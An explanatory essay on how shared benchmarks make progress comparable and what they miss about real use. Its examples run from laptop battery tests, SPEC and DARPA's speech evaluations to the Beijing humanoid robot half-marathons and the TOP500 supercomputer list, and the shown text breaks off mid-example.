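# Shared benchmarks: how a common test tracks progress from year to year, and what it misses about real use

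## What a shared benchmark is and why it makes progress comparable

A shared benchmark is a fixed task, a metric and a set of rules that many makers use to test their systems. Buyers use such tests to choose between products, and researchers and governments use them to track a technology over the years. The TOP500 list has ranked supercomputers since 1993 by their speed on one equation-solving problem. In 2025 and 2026, makers of humanoid robots entered their machines in a half-marathon in Beijing. The word comes from surveying, where surveyors measure other places from a known point called a bench mark.

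Suppose firm A advertises a laptop with 20 hours of battery life and firm B advertises one with 14. A's engineers left a text document open on a dim screen, while B's engineers streamed video at full brightness. Nobody can tell from these figures which laptop lasts longer, because the six-hour gap reflects differences in both the laptops and the tests. A magazine then charges both laptops fully, sets both screens to the same brightness, plays the same film on a loop and times how long each one runs. A's laptop lasts 12 hours and B's lasts 15. B's laptop is better for playing that film at that brightness, and the difference can't be due to the test because both laptops took the same one.

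The task is what the system has to do, in this case play the film until the battery is empty. The metric is the number that sums up how well it did, here the hours of playback. The run rules are the written rules for how a tester may obtain a score, such as how bright to set the screen and whether to close other programs first.

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit organisation founded in 1988 to set standard computer benchmarks, says a useful benchmark should also give similar results when repeated, run on many kinds of machine, and check that the machine really did the work. The last requirement matters because a computer can look fast by doing less. If a test program runs a loop a billion times and prints nothing, the compiler (the software that turns source code into machine instructions) may simply leave the loop out, making the machine seem a billion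 times faster. A program that hits an error halfway through may also appear to finish in half the time.

### The argument for a common task

The case for a shared benchmark rests on a short argument:

1. Every system does the same task.
2. Every tester uses the same metric and follows the same run rules.
3. All serious makers take part.
4. The task, the metric and the rules stay the same from year to year.
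5. Therefore a difference between two scores, across makers or across years, is a difference between the systems.

Two scores are comparable when the difference between them reflects the systems and not the way people tested them. As in any controlled experiment, testers hold everything fixed except the thing under study. The comparison also assumes that random variation is small relative to the differences of interest. To reduce the effect of chance, SPEC's rules require testers to run its processor suite three times and report the median, or twice and report the slower result.

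Results from different tasks are no more comparable than the advertised 20 and 14 hours. Even small changes to a task can cause this problem, and SPEC warns against slightly modified versions of well-known tests when the changes are undocumented. If the task is the same but the rules differ, the score depends partly on how the tester ran it. A careful engineer who switches off the wireless connection will get more hours out of the same laptop. For AI language models, such rules are still unsettled. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge" and asked for comments on a first draft of its own.

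When a serious maker doesn't enter, the comparison among the others is still sound, but the top score may not belong to the best existing system. Selective entry is worse for tracking progress, because if makers enter only in years when they expect to do well, changes in the yearly scores reflect who entered as well as how the technology changed.

When a benchmark's task or rules change between years, results can still be compared within each year, but not from one year to the next. SPEC replaced its 2017 processor suite with a new one in 2026 and offers no formula for converting scores from one to the other. Machines that did well on the old suite will often do well on the new one, but SPEC expects the correlation to be far from perfect.

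### Level, ranking and trend

People use benchmark scores to judge how good a system is (the level), which system is better (the ranking), and how fast systems improve (the trend). A traveller whose laptop must last through a ten-hour flight needs to know the level. Someone choosing between two laptops at the same price needs only the ranking, and an investor who asks whether batteries are getting better needs the trend.

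The level is the hardest to get from a benchmark, because it depends on representativeness: how closely the test's tasks and conditions resemble those of actual use. Few people watch one film on a loop. A simple model shows why the ranking and the trend can survive a test that resembles real use poorly. It is an illustration, and no one has measured its quantities for laptops:

score = performance in use × gap

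The gap between test and use is the ratio of performance on the test to performance in actual use. If A's laptop lasts 8 hours in ordinary office work and B's lasts 10, and the film test overstates both by a factor of 1.5, the scores are 12 and 15 hours, as in the magazine. Both scores are 50 percent too high, but B's laptop lasts 25 percent longer than A's both on the test and in use, because the factor of 1.5 applies to both laptops and cancels when they are compared.

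The same happens over time. If A's next model scores 15 hours where the old one scored 12, and the gap is still a factor of 1.5, then battery life in use went from 8 hours to 10. The improvement is 25 percent both on the test and in the office. Only the ratios match. B leads A by three hours on the test but by two in use. SPEC relies on similar arithmetic when it expresses each processor's speed relative to an old reference machine. The ratio between two processors is the same whichever reference machine SPEC uses.

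The gap can also differ by maker. If A fits its laptop with a chip that plays video on very little power but does nothing for office work, its gap rises to 2 and its score to 16 hours. A now ranks above B, which scores 15, although B's laptop still lasts two hours longer on a working day (10 hours against 8). In general, the ranking reverses when the worse product's gap exceeds the better product's by a larger factor than the true difference between them. Here the true difference is a factor of 1.25 and the gaps differ by a factor of 1.33, which is just enough to reverse the ranking.

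If the gap between scores and performance in use changes over time, it distorts comparisons between years. Suppose scores rise by 10 percent a year, while the ratio of score to performance in use grows by 4 percent a year for every maker. Real improvement is then about 5.8 percent a year. After ten years, scores have grown 2.6-fold and performance in use 1.75-fold. Each year's ranking is still correct, so the drift can't be detected from any single year's table.

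| Gap between test and use | Level | Ranking | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all makers, constant over time | Wrong unless someone has measured the gap | Right | Right |
| Differs by maker, constant over time | Wrong, by a different factor for each maker | May be wrong | Right for each maker separately |
| Same for all makers, drifts over time | Wrong by a changing factor | Right within a year | Wrong |
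| Differs by maker and drifts | Wrong | May be wrong | Wrong |

Many charts of progress plot only the best score of each year, regardless of who holds it, instead of following each maker separately. If maker A, with its video chip, joins the test in the second year, the record rises from 15 hours to 16, even though maker B's laptop still lasts longest in actual use.

By a rough measure in slides from ISIP, a speech-processing research group, speech recognisers typically perform two to four times worse in the field than on an evaluation. The discipline regarded a word error rate below 10 percent as acceptable, but a system with 6 percent errors on the test would make 12 to 24 percent in the field, enough to make it useless to many customers. Rankings could also change. A recogniser with 5 percent errors on the test and a fourfold gap would make 20 percent in use, more than the 16 percent made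 by a rival with 8 percent on the test and a twofold gap. But the range may come mostly from differences between tasks, in which case the ranking on any one task would hold.

Machine learning research has better evidence on rankings. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that image-recognition models rank in largely the same order on different datasets, though their accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar ones. A gap that is roughly equal for all makers would produce that pattern. The essay makes this claim more cautiously for language models. Their makers train them on text from the web, and outsiders cannot see how much or which text they use, so one model may have had far more practice at the kind of question on the test. The proposed remedy is to train every model on the same practice material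 just before the test, a rule intended to make the gap equal for all makers.

### What moves the gap

Contamination is an extreme form of unequal preparation, in which the data a developer used to train an AI model includes test questions or answers. The model can then reproduce answers it could not have worked out, so its score rises without a matching rise in usefulness. If the models being compared have all seen the questions equally, their ranking may still be accurate, but their scores are too high. If older models had not seen the questions, the trend over time is also unreliable.

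Makers also respond to the test itself. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people are rewarded for raising it. A's video chip is a small example. Nobody cheated, and the chip helps buyers who watch films all day, but the firm spent its engineering budget on what the magazine tested, so the score now overstates what the laptop does for everyone else. Goodhart's law is a reason to expect the gap between scores and real use to grow as a benchmark gets older and better known, but it can't be used to predict how fast.

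A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Current methods correctly read about 99.87 percent of the handwritten digits in MNIST, once a standard test for machine learning, so ranking systems by their remaining errors is hardly worthwhile. The multiplication in the laptop example also fails near a maximum score. Hours have no upper limit, but a percentage of correct answers stops at 100, so no constant factor can relate test scores to real use across the whole range. Error rates work better because a fall from 2 percent to 1 percent is still a halving.

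### Why realistic tests are harder to compare

The obvious way to bring the gap close to one is to test real work. SPEC writes that the best test of a computer is the buyer's own application with the buyer's own workload. Few buyers manage this, it explains, because it may be difficult to cut the relevant part out of a large program or to strip confidential information from the data. A result on one company's private accounts is also of no use to another company, which cannot run the same test on a different machine.

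Real work also varies. One office writes letters and another edits video, and the same office does different things in March and in August. A test has to use one fixed version of the work, so it leaves out most of this variety.

Repeating real work in a benchmark takes money and time. For the 2026 processor suite, SPEC collected 70 candidate programs from real applications and offered rewards of up to $9,000 to outsiders whose submissions it adopted. Its volunteer committee spent hundreds of hours managing the candidates. Tom's Hardware's *New server-focused SPEC CPU 2026 benchmarking suite has results* reports that SPEC rejected two widely used AI programs, llama.cpp, which runs language models, and whisper.cpp, which transcribes speech. To run them on every maker's processor, the committee had to restrict them to portable code and remove the instructions written for particular chips. This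 made the test fair to all makers, but the programs then behaved in a fundamentally different way from the versions people use.

Grading is the other obstacle. A computer can count the wrong words in a transcript by comparing it with a correct one, but the usefulness of a meeting summary has to be judged by the people who missed the meeting, who are slow, expensive and likely to disagree. Benchmark designers therefore tend to choose tasks with checkable answers. In *Evaluation Driven Research*, an account of a US government programme on text processing that began in 1989, John Prange warned against this with the old joke about a man who loses his watch across the road but looks for it under the street lamp because the light is better there. He argued that an evaluation draws effort towards whatever it measures, so an easy but inappropriate metric does active harm.

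Prange also wanted the metrics to serve several audiences. Analysts who would use the systems had to see a connection with their own work, sponsors had to be able to measure progress over time, and researchers needed enough detail to improve their algorithms. A single number can be enough for sponsors while giving researchers almost none of the detail they need.

Funding can reduce the tradeoff between making a benchmark comparable and making it representative of real use. Ian Soboroff's *Shared Data and Community Evaluations* describes how this happened with search engines. In the 1960s Cyril Cleverdon built what may have been the first shared test set for search, known as Cranfield, which had 1,400 abstracts from aerospace engineering articles and 200 queries. Other groups built their own over the next two decades, but none went much beyond 10,000 documents because collecting and labelling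 them cost too much. In 1991 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, asked NIST for a collection of about a million documents. NIST paid for work that no single research team could afford, and it set up a recurring workshop, TREC, whose participants helped choose which documents needed labels. The larger collection was closer to what search engines handle in real use, and everyone could still run the same test on it.

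### DARPA's evaluations and the common task framework

When DARPA came to TREC, it had been organising most of its speech and language research around shared tests since 1987. The practice began as an attempt to "ensure against fraud", according to Mark Liberman, a linguist who has written the best-known account of these programmes. He wrote this in the abstract of a talk at the 2011 annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

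The suspicion went back to the 1960s. In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), the statistician David Donoho retells Liberman's history, starting with John R. Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs. Pierce was asked to review American research on machine translation and judged the field susceptible to "glamor and deceit" because researchers admired theories of language and paid too little attention to whether anything got translated. Funding fell to almost nothing and stayed there for decades. In the mid-1980s Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, won new money for speech and language research by promising to evaluate it. In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, Church and Hestness (2019) doubt that any other kind of programme could have found funding in America at the time, and recall that many researchers resisted this one.

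Pallett (1987), in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, described how the first speech test would work. In the last week of February, the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) sent recordings of 100 sentences to the two contractors taking part, Carnegie Mellon University and the company BBN. Ten people had read ten sentences each for systems meant to understand any speaker, and four people had read 25 each for systems adjusted to a particular voice. A sentence counted as correct only if the system got every word right and added none. The scoring conventions even covered place names, with "Hong Kong" counted as one word and "Bering Strait" as two. The rules forbade the contractors to tune their systems on the test sentences.

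Even so, this first test in the series had two weaknesses as a common task. Each contractor could use its own scoring software, within general requirements. The test was also contaminated, because all its sentences came from a pool of 2,200 that both contractors already had, and some of the grammars they used to narrow down the possible word sequences had been fitted to that pool, test sentences included. The rules let researchers reuse the sentences to show the effect of different techniques, and Pallett warned that use on this scale amounts to training on the test.

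The second part of the test was meant to be more realistic, so visitors spoke to the systems in person. They sat in a conference room or computer lab and wore the same model of headset microphone as the speakers in the recordings. Two of the three visitors were supposed to read 30 sentences, waiting for the system to recognise each one before reading the next. In half an hour, the systems got through only three to five sentences. The contractors processed the rest later, off-line, much as they had processed the recordings.

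Later evaluations tightened the arrangement, and Donoho, taking the term from Liberman, describes its mature form as the common task framework. He lists these ingredients:

- a public set of training data, in which each example comes with its correct label
- a group of enrolled competitors, who all try to infer from those data a rule for predicting the labels
- a referee, who runs each submitted rule on test data that the competitors have never seen and reports the score automatically.

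Having a referee fixes both problems from March 1987, because one party does all the scoring and competitors cannot tune their systems to sentences they do not have.

Donoho also reports Liberman's summary of how such programmes turned out. Error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year until they approach a floor that depends on the task and the quality of the data. At a tenth a year, for example, an error rate of 20 percent falls to about 12 percent after five years and 7 percent after ten. Researchers also reuse the shared data in unplanned ways. Most of the progress comes from many small improvements, and even a gain of 1 percent can be worth celebrating. A test has to be precise enough to detect gains that small. A system that gets half of 100 sentences right has a margin of chance of about five percentage points either way, so the sentence scores on the 1987 test could not have distinguished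 a gain of 1 percent from chance.

Donoho writes that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that applied the framework systematically. The pattern is real, but it does not prove that the framework caused the success. Tasks with plentiful labelled examples and an automatic score are easy to turn into benchmarks, and learning algorithms also do well on them, so some of these fields might have advanced quickly anyway. Church and Hestness think their field is much better off for its evaluations, but they worry about a decline into "mindless metrics", with publication depending on little besides numbers.

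Donoho is also too quick to conclude that a winning rule is "essentially ready for immediate deployment" because the competition has already tested it. One of his own footnotes contains a counterexample. Netflix paid $1 million to the team that best predicted its customers' film choices, but it never put the winning algorithm into service.

The practice of having a referee keep the test data hidden did not last everywhere. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, statistical theory called for locking test sets away, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet for anyone to download. This was convenient while developers chose their own training data, but it became a hazard once they began to train models on the web at large, which could include the test sets. In July 2026 NIST (2026) announced a programme in which developers can volunteer their AI models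 for testing on blind data, in a closed environment, with common metrics and scoring.

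## The Beijing humanoid robot half-marathon, 2025 and 2026

Beijing E-Town, an industrial district in the south-east of the Chinese capital, has held two half-marathons for humanoid robots, on 19 April 2025 and 19 April 2026. The robots must cover 21.0975 kilometres of road and parkland on two legs, in a lane separate from the human runners. The metric is the time taken, and the rules set out how a team may help its robot along the way. Like the TOP500 list of supercomputers, the race gives every maker one number to improve. The entry conditions in the Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon to Be Held in Beijing E-Town!* (2025) were loose. A robot had to look humanoid, walk or run on two legs, and have no wheels.

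### Speed and finishing rate

A robot called Tiangong Ultra won the first race, in 2025, in 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. Six teams finished, out of 20 according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026) or 21 according to Smithsonian magazine's *Humanoid Robots Just Raced Alongside Human Runners in a World-First Half-Marathon*. A Lightning, a model from the Chinese phone maker Honor, won the 2026 race in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human world record of 57:20. The organisers counted 102 teams and 47 finishers in the second race, according to the Shanghai newspaper 新民晚报 (2026).

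| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 or 21 | 102 |
| Teams that finished | 6 | 47 |
| Share that finished | about 30% | 46% |
| Winning time | 2:40:42 | 0:50:26 |
| Winner's average speed | 7.9 km/h | 25.1 km/h |

The winning time fell from 9,642 seconds in 2025 to 3,026 in 2026, so the winner's average speed was about 3.2 times as high. The share of teams that finished was only about 1.5 times as high.

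The finishing rate may still be more useful to a buyer than the record. A record depends on one robot, which its maker can design for the race. Bloomberg's *China's first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025) describes Tiangong Ultra as tailor-made for the event by X-Humanoid, a government-backed research institute. The finishing rate covers the whole field, including teams with ordinary production robots, and it measures reliability, which every user needs. Even a fast robot is of little use to a warehouse if it breaks down on half its outings.

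The rise in the finishing rate is uncertain because the 2025 field was so small. The rate rose 16 percentage points, from 6 of 20 robots in 2025 to 47 of 102 in 2026. That is about 1.4 times the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between samples of these sizes), so luck could account for it. But the six finishers in 2025 include some that exceeded the four-hour limit. Bloomberg reported that only four of 21 robots, or 19 percent, finished within it. If all 47 finishers in 2026 met that year's limit of 3 hours and 40 minutes, the on-time rate more than doubled, and the rise is about 2.7 times its standard error.

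The rules let teams replace a broken robot during the race, so a team could finish using more than one. *Humanoid robot beats human half marathon record in China race* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of robots in 2026 at more than 300, or about three per team. The share of robots able to run the whole course without being replaced may therefore be lower than 46 percent.

### Whether it was the same test twice

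The 2026 race was the same distance as the 2025 race but ran in the opposite direction. In 2025 the robots started at Nanhaizi Park and finished by Tongming Lake. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026), the second race started at Kechuang 17th Street, next to the lake, and finished in the park. The slopes were therefore reversed on any streets the two routes shared. Xu and colleagues describe the 2026 course as harder, with several corners of nearly 90 degrees.

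| Rule | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Nanhaizi Park to Tongming Lake | Tongming Lake to Nanhaizi Park |
| Battery changes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Replacement robots | Allowed, with a time penalty | Allowed, with a time penalty |
| Remote control | Allowed, no adjustment | Allowed, time multiplied by 1.2 |
| People running with the robot | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Time limit | About 3:30 as first announced, 4:00 as reported on the day | 3:40 |

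The rule on batteries changed least. Before the first race, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Insider Details of Humanoid Robot Marathon Regulations Unveiled* (2025) advised teams to finish on one robot and one battery, but allowed them to change both. Tiangong Ultra's crew changed its battery three times. In 2026 Banxing Technology, a small Shanghai firm that 新民晚报 followed through the race, changed its robot's battery seven times, because each charge lasted only three or four kilometres. The clock kept running during these stops, but the crew finished the first change in under 20 seconds. A robot with a poor battery therefore loses little time if its crew is quick.

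Replacement robots caused a dispute in the first year. When registration opened in March 2025, the organisers announced a penalty of ten minutes per replacement. The third robot to cross the line had used three replacements, which would have meant a 30-minute penalty under that rule. According to Bloomberg, the penalty was more than an hour and moved the robot down to fourth place, and its team complained that the rule had changed to its disadvantage. In 2026 the penalty seems to have been 15 minutes for the first replacement and 20 for the second.

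The largest change in 2026 was in how people could guide the robots. Tiangong Ultra won in 2025 by following a man who ran ahead of it with a signalling device on his lower back, and operators with joysticks ran beside most of the other robots. In *2026北京亦庄人形机器人半程马拉松将实现人机共跑*, 孙 (2025) reported for China's Science and Technology Daily that the organisers of the 2026 race had banned accompanying runners and told remote operators to stay in their vehicles unless they had to get out. The ban ruled out the method Tiangong Ultra had used to win.

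None of these changes can explain the threefold rise in winning speed, from 7.9 to 25.1 kilometres an hour. Both winning times are raw times, with no multiplier applied, and the new rules on accompanying runners made the second race harder, if anything. Weather may have mattered more, since heat slows these robots down and the 2026 race began on a cool morning, but it can't account for an increase that large.

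A bigger problem for the trend is that different makers entered each year. Bloomberg noted that some of China's most promising robotics firms, including Unitree, did not enter in 2025. A customer did enter a Unitree robot, which fell, but it was not running the company's own software. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Humans and Robots to Run Same Course* (2026) reports that the 2026 field included 26 brands, which it called nearly all the major players. The winning time in 2025 may have been much slower than the best robots of the time could have run, in which case the factor of 3.2 overstates a year's progress.

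Comparing the same makers across both years avoids this problem. Xu and colleagues report that Tiangong Ultra finished the 2026 race in 1 hour and 15 minutes without human intervention. That is about 2.1 times as fast as its 2025 run, and Honor's lead over Tiangong Ultra in 2026 accounts for the remaining factor of 1.5. Banxing's robot ran at 1.8 metres per second in the first race and started the second at 4 metres per second, 2.2 times as fast. Two makers are a small sample, and Banxing's figures are running speeds that leave out stops, but a doubling is probably a better estimate of one year's improvement than a tripling.

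The 2026 race included a robot that could be used to check whether the course had become harder. Xinhua's photographs show that one team, Tianyi, ran a robot labelled Tiangong Ultra-2025. If that robot was mechanically unchanged, any difference between its time and the previous year's 2:40:42 would come from the course, the rules, the weather and any new software.

### How the multiplier decided the 2026 result

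The fastest robot in 2026 did not win. The Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) relays a Chinese report that a remote-controlled robot, also from Honor, crossed the line first after 48 minutes and 19 seconds. The rules multiplied its time by 1.2:

48:19 × 1.2 = 57:59

That put it more than seven minutes behind the autonomous winner's 50:26, and behind two other autonomous Honor robots that finished in about 51 and 53 minutes. A remote-controlled robot would have had to finish in about 42 minutes to win. Under the 2025 rules, which timed every form of control the same way, the 48:19 robot would have won.

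The winner took only 4.4 percent longer than the remote-controlled robot, so any multiplier above 1.044 would have produced the same champion. Their times are the only rough guide to how much remote control helped, since both robots came from the same maker. One pair of runs is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest the 20 percent advantage that a multiplier of 1.2 would offset.

Liang Liang, deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Institute of Electronics, told Xinhua that the coefficient was meant to encourage work on autonomous navigation, which robots will need for more everyday uses. The organisers did not present it as a measured correction. The incentive is reasonable, but a ranking under these rules does not reflect speed alone, so the raw times are better for tracking speed from year to year.

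About 46 percent of autonomous teams finished, nearly the same rate as remote-controlled teams. About 38 percent of the 102 teams, or roughly 39, entered the autonomous category, and 18 of them finished. Of the roughly 63 remote-controlled teams, 29 finished. Autonomous navigation may still be harder, because stronger teams may have been more likely to attempt it.

### Which robot crashed

News reports disagree about which Lightning robot hit a barrier and needed people to set it upright. Semafor's *China's robot half marathon shows off humanoid advances* (2026) reports that the winner crashed and describes it as remote-controlled. BroBible (2026), an entertainment site, reports that the remote-controlled robot that finished in 48:19 fell, but also quotes a social media post that says the winner did. The names add to the confusion, because several teams ran robots of this model and "Lightning",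 "Flash" and "Shandian" are all versions of the same Chinese name. Jones (2026), in *Robot runners beat humans in Beijing half-marathon*, calls the winner Shandian and the remote-controlled robot Lightning, as if they were different models.

The winning team, Qitiandasheng or "Monkey King", competed in the autonomous category, according to Xinhua's captions and the Associated Press. Semafor was wrong about this. The scoring also supports the autonomous listing, because a remote-controlled robot with a raw time of 50:26 would have scored 60:31 and missed the podium.

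The claim that the winning robot fell is unproven. The Associated Press, which distinguishes the two robots most carefully, reports only that one robot bumped into a barrier and does not say which. Neither Xinhua nor the municipal government mentions a crash by the winner, so the claim rests on weaker sources.

李 (2026), writing for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, reports that even with robots in the "autonomous" category, the rules allowed people to intervene in four kinds of situation.

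### What the race measured

Heat is the main obstacle to robots running this far. In Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026), Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, said that motors have been good enough for short runs for some time, but that over a long distance "the cooling is the bottleneck". Honor's engineers pumped liquid around the motors, much as some desktop computers cool their chips. Other teams strapped ice packs to their robots or sprayed coolant on the joints at the aid stations.

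Banxing raced without such a system. The firm entered the robot it sells, with few modifications, and set it to run at 4 metres per second. Its engineers followed in a vehicle and watched the joint temperatures on the remote control. At 120 °C a joint's protection cuts its power, and the robot begins to lean to one side. When the engineers saw it lean, they slowed it to 3.6 metres per second, and it kept going. The course takes about 98 minutes at that speed, but the robot needed nearly three hours, so stops and slower stretches evidently added more time than the lower running speed did.

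The other major factor was the design of the legs. Lightning's are about 95 centimetres long, and Ding pointed to the large motors at the hips and knees and the very light shins and feet, which lose less energy each time a foot hits the ground. Scientific American compared the robot's build to "a greyhound, not a house cleaner". The gap between race performance and real use is probably larger for a robot like this than for Banxing's stock robot, for the same reason as with the laptop that has a special video chip. A robot that finished an hour later might be better at lifting boxes.

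The race tested navigation much less severely. The organisers gave each team a dedicated assistant for services such as mapping the course, as the Beijing Municipal Government (2025) had announced. An overnight rehearsal a week before the start simulated the whole event, including route navigation and emergency response, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Race to Start This Weekend!* (2026). On race day, support crews followed the robots. Autonomous robots still had to keep their balance and stay on course for 21 kilometres, but their makers already knew the route.

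### Brooks, Fern and the case for endurance

Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at MIT who co-founded the robot vacuum company iRobot, called the race "just a stupid publicity stunt". He argues that people confuse performance with competence. When a person runs a half-marathon, we can infer a good deal about their balance, eyesight and stamina, because these come together in humans, but they don't have to in a robot. A machine can run 21 kilometres on a mapped road and still be unable to cross a crowded room without hurting someone. Brooks would have been impressed by a robot that ran safely among people, and he thinks the field is nowhere near that.

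Alan Fern of Oregon State University, who has spent much of his career training two-legged robots to walk, objected to the first race on similar grounds. He argued that running and dancing are interesting to watch but reveal little about useful work or basic intelligence. He said the improvement in the 2026 race came from engineering and investment, with no scientific advance in how robots walk. The autonomous robots, he said, were autonomous for that one task, as a car is when it follows its lane on a motorway. He would have learned more from watching a robot try to find its way through a busy market in an unfamiliar place.

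Yet Fern had also expected no robot to finish in 2025 and was "very impressed" that any did, which is the core of the reply to both men. Yu Yiran of the consultancy CIC told Xu and colleagues that long-distance running essentially tests durability and reliability, which any working machine needs. Zhao Mingguo, who heads a robot control laboratory at Tsinghua University, argues that progress comes more easily when teams work on the same problem under the same rules, and that the race lets them check endurance and navigation on a common platform. TechRepublic's *China's Robot Half Marathon Was More Than a Stunt* (2026) adds that a 21-kilometre outdoor race exposes faults that a polished demonstration can hide. A company can film ten attempts and publish only the best one, but in Beijing everyone could see that 55 of the 102 teams failed to finish.

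Both sides can be right. Brooks and Fern deny that the race results show the robots' general ability, and Yu and Zhao claim only that the race can track durability from year to year. But Brooks goes too far when he says that nothing in the race is useful in any application. Better cooling and stronger joints could well help in a factory, and Honor's engineer Du Xiaodi told the Associated Press that some of this technology "might be transferred".

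Nobody has shown that the robots that last longest on the road also last longest at work. A factory robot bends, lifts and turns for a whole shift, which strains different joints than running does. As robots get faster, a fixed-distance race also tests them for less time. The 2025 winner ran for 2 hours and 40 minutes, and the 2026 winner for only 50 minutes, though at much higher power. X-Humanoid's chief technology officer said after the first race that he wanted robots able to operate around the clock, but a half-marathon tests this only briefly, with pauses to change batteries.

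Jonathan Hurst, who built the running robot Cassie with Fern, compared the criticism to complaining that the first cars could not fly. His company, Agility Robotics, has spent much of the past two years getting its humanoid robot to work safely in a warehouse, which the race doesn't test.

### Hand tasks at the August 2026 robot games

Beijing also hosts the World Humanoid Robot Games, whose second edition ran from 22 to 26 August 2026, according to China Daily's *World Humanoid Robot Games draws 2,056 entries to Beijing* (2026). The 2,056 robots belonged to 666 teams from 16 countries, according to *Can humanoid robots move beyond the games?* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2026). Much of the programme was athletics. A Lightning robot ran 1,500 metres in 2:30.22, nearly a minute faster than the human record. In the article by Sun, Tao and colleagues, Zhou Changjiu, vice president of the RoboCup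 Federation, which organises robot football, says that each event tests a different ability, with sprints testing speed and marathons testing battery endurance. His description of marathons doesn't fit the Beijing half-marathon very well, because a team could change batteries seven times.

The newer events are closer to real work. Robots had to drive screws, open bottle caps and pick up beads with tweezers, and the organisers scored them on speed and accuracy, according to 央视新闻's *英媒：中国机器人技术十年间加速跃升* (2026), a Chinese state television report that draws on Reuters. Analysts quoted in the report consider the hand one of the hardest parts of a humanoid robot to get right. A factory might pay for a robot that can drive screws, so a good score on that task is better evidence of usefulness than a fast half-marathon.

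A new event has no earlier results, so in its first year it can show a ranking but not a trend. It also needs more detailed rules than a race. A half-marathon is 21.0975 kilometres every year, but organisers of a screw-driving contest must specify the size of the screw, how tight it has to be and whether the robot may practise on the same board beforehand. If they make the task harder each time the robots master it, scores from different years will no longer be comparable.

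A rescue contest in Beijing E-Town shows how quickly a test can change. Its first edition, held alongside the half-marathon in April 2026, had 17 obstacles. For October the organisers planned 14, with tasks for humanoid robots such as opening doors, shutting off valves and putting out fires, according to Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Beijing to host robotics competition in October*. People would like robots to do these jobs, but nobody can measure six months of progress by comparing a total score over 17 obstacles with one over 14. The organisers could solve most of the problem by keeping a few obstacles identical from one edition to the next and publishing a separate result for each.

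The next half-marathon is due on 18 April 2027. The detailed rules had not been published when the Beijing Municipal Government's *2027 Beijing E-Town Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Opens Global Registration* (2026) appeared in August. In *北京亦庄人形机器人半马全球招募正式启动* (2026), the city's main newspaper, 北京日报, promised a bigger race with a better format, which may well mean the rules will change again. The results could still be compared with those from 2026 if the organisers publish each team's raw time, form of control, battery changes and replacement robots, because anyone could then score the 2027 field under the 2026 rules.

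## Supercomputers ranked by one equation-solving problem since 1993

The TOP500 list of supercomputers has come out every June and November since 1993, and the November 2026 edition was the 68th. It always ranks computers by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations, and it lists the 500 fastest of those whose owners or makers submit a result.

Scores are in flops, or floating-point operations per second. One operation is an addition or multiplication of two 64-bit numbers, which have about 16 significant digits. A megaflop is a million operations per second, a gigaflop a billion, a petaflop a million billion and an exaflop a billion billion.

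### From a timing table to a ranking

In the 1970s Jack Dongarra, Cleve Moler and their colleagues wrote LINPACK, a package of programs for solving linear equations. They asked two dozen universities and laboratories to try it on their computers and time how long it took to solve 100 equations with 100 unknowns. Moler recalls in MathWorks' *The LINPACK Benchmark* that Yale's DEC-10 did not have enough memory for the problem, so the team used 75 equations and extrapolated. The fastest machine was a Cray-1 at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Boulder, at 14 megaflops.

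An appendix of the 1979 LINPACK Users' Guide listed the timings for 23 computers so that users could estimate how long their own problems would take. Dongarra kept adding computers to the table, mostly as a hobby. He called the benchmark "in some sense, an accident" in an interview with Sieslack, *Jack Dongarra on TOP500*.

The TOP500 list grew out of a count of the world's supercomputers that Hans Meuer of the University of Mannheim used to present at the opening of an annual conference. By the end of the 1980s the count meant little, because makers were selling small versions of the classic machines alongside new designs with many processors, and it was unclear which of them were supercomputers. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) describes the solution reached after two years of experiments, which was to rank machines by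 speed and keep the top 500, so that the definition of a supercomputer would change with the technology.

Strohmaier and colleagues wanted measured speeds because makers published estimates for machines that did not work reliably or did not exist. They also wanted a single benchmark with results for nearly every machine, and LINPACK had by far the most results. The NAS Parallel Benchmarks resembled real scientific programs more closely than LINPACK did, but none had results for more than 40 percent of the systems. Strohmaier and colleagues write that they never claimed LINPACK was representative of scientific computing, and that they aimed to collect figures others could reproduce and compare.

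According to TOP500 (2026), the first list was a one-time exercise for a small conference in Mannheim. Its compilers made another later that year for a conference in the United States, and found the comparison between the two so informative that they continued.

### How the test works

The benchmark now takes the form of HPL (High Performance Linpack), a program that anyone can download. A run goes as follows:

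1. The program generates n equations with n unknowns, using pseudo-random coefficients. The system is dense, meaning that practically every equation contains every unknown.
2. It eliminates the unknowns one at a time. It subtracts multiples of one equation from all the remaining ones so that the first unknown disappears from them, then does the same for the next unknown, until the last equation has only one left.
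3. It solves that last equation, puts the answer into the one before it, and works backwards until it has every unknown.
4. It generates the original equations again and checks how well the solution satisfies them. Netlib's *HPL Algorithm* describes the threshold, which allows an error of roughly the size that rounding makes unavoidable.
5. The score is a fixed number of operations, about 2n³/3, divided by the time taken.

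A system of two equations shows the elimination:

x + 3y = 10
4x + 2y = 20

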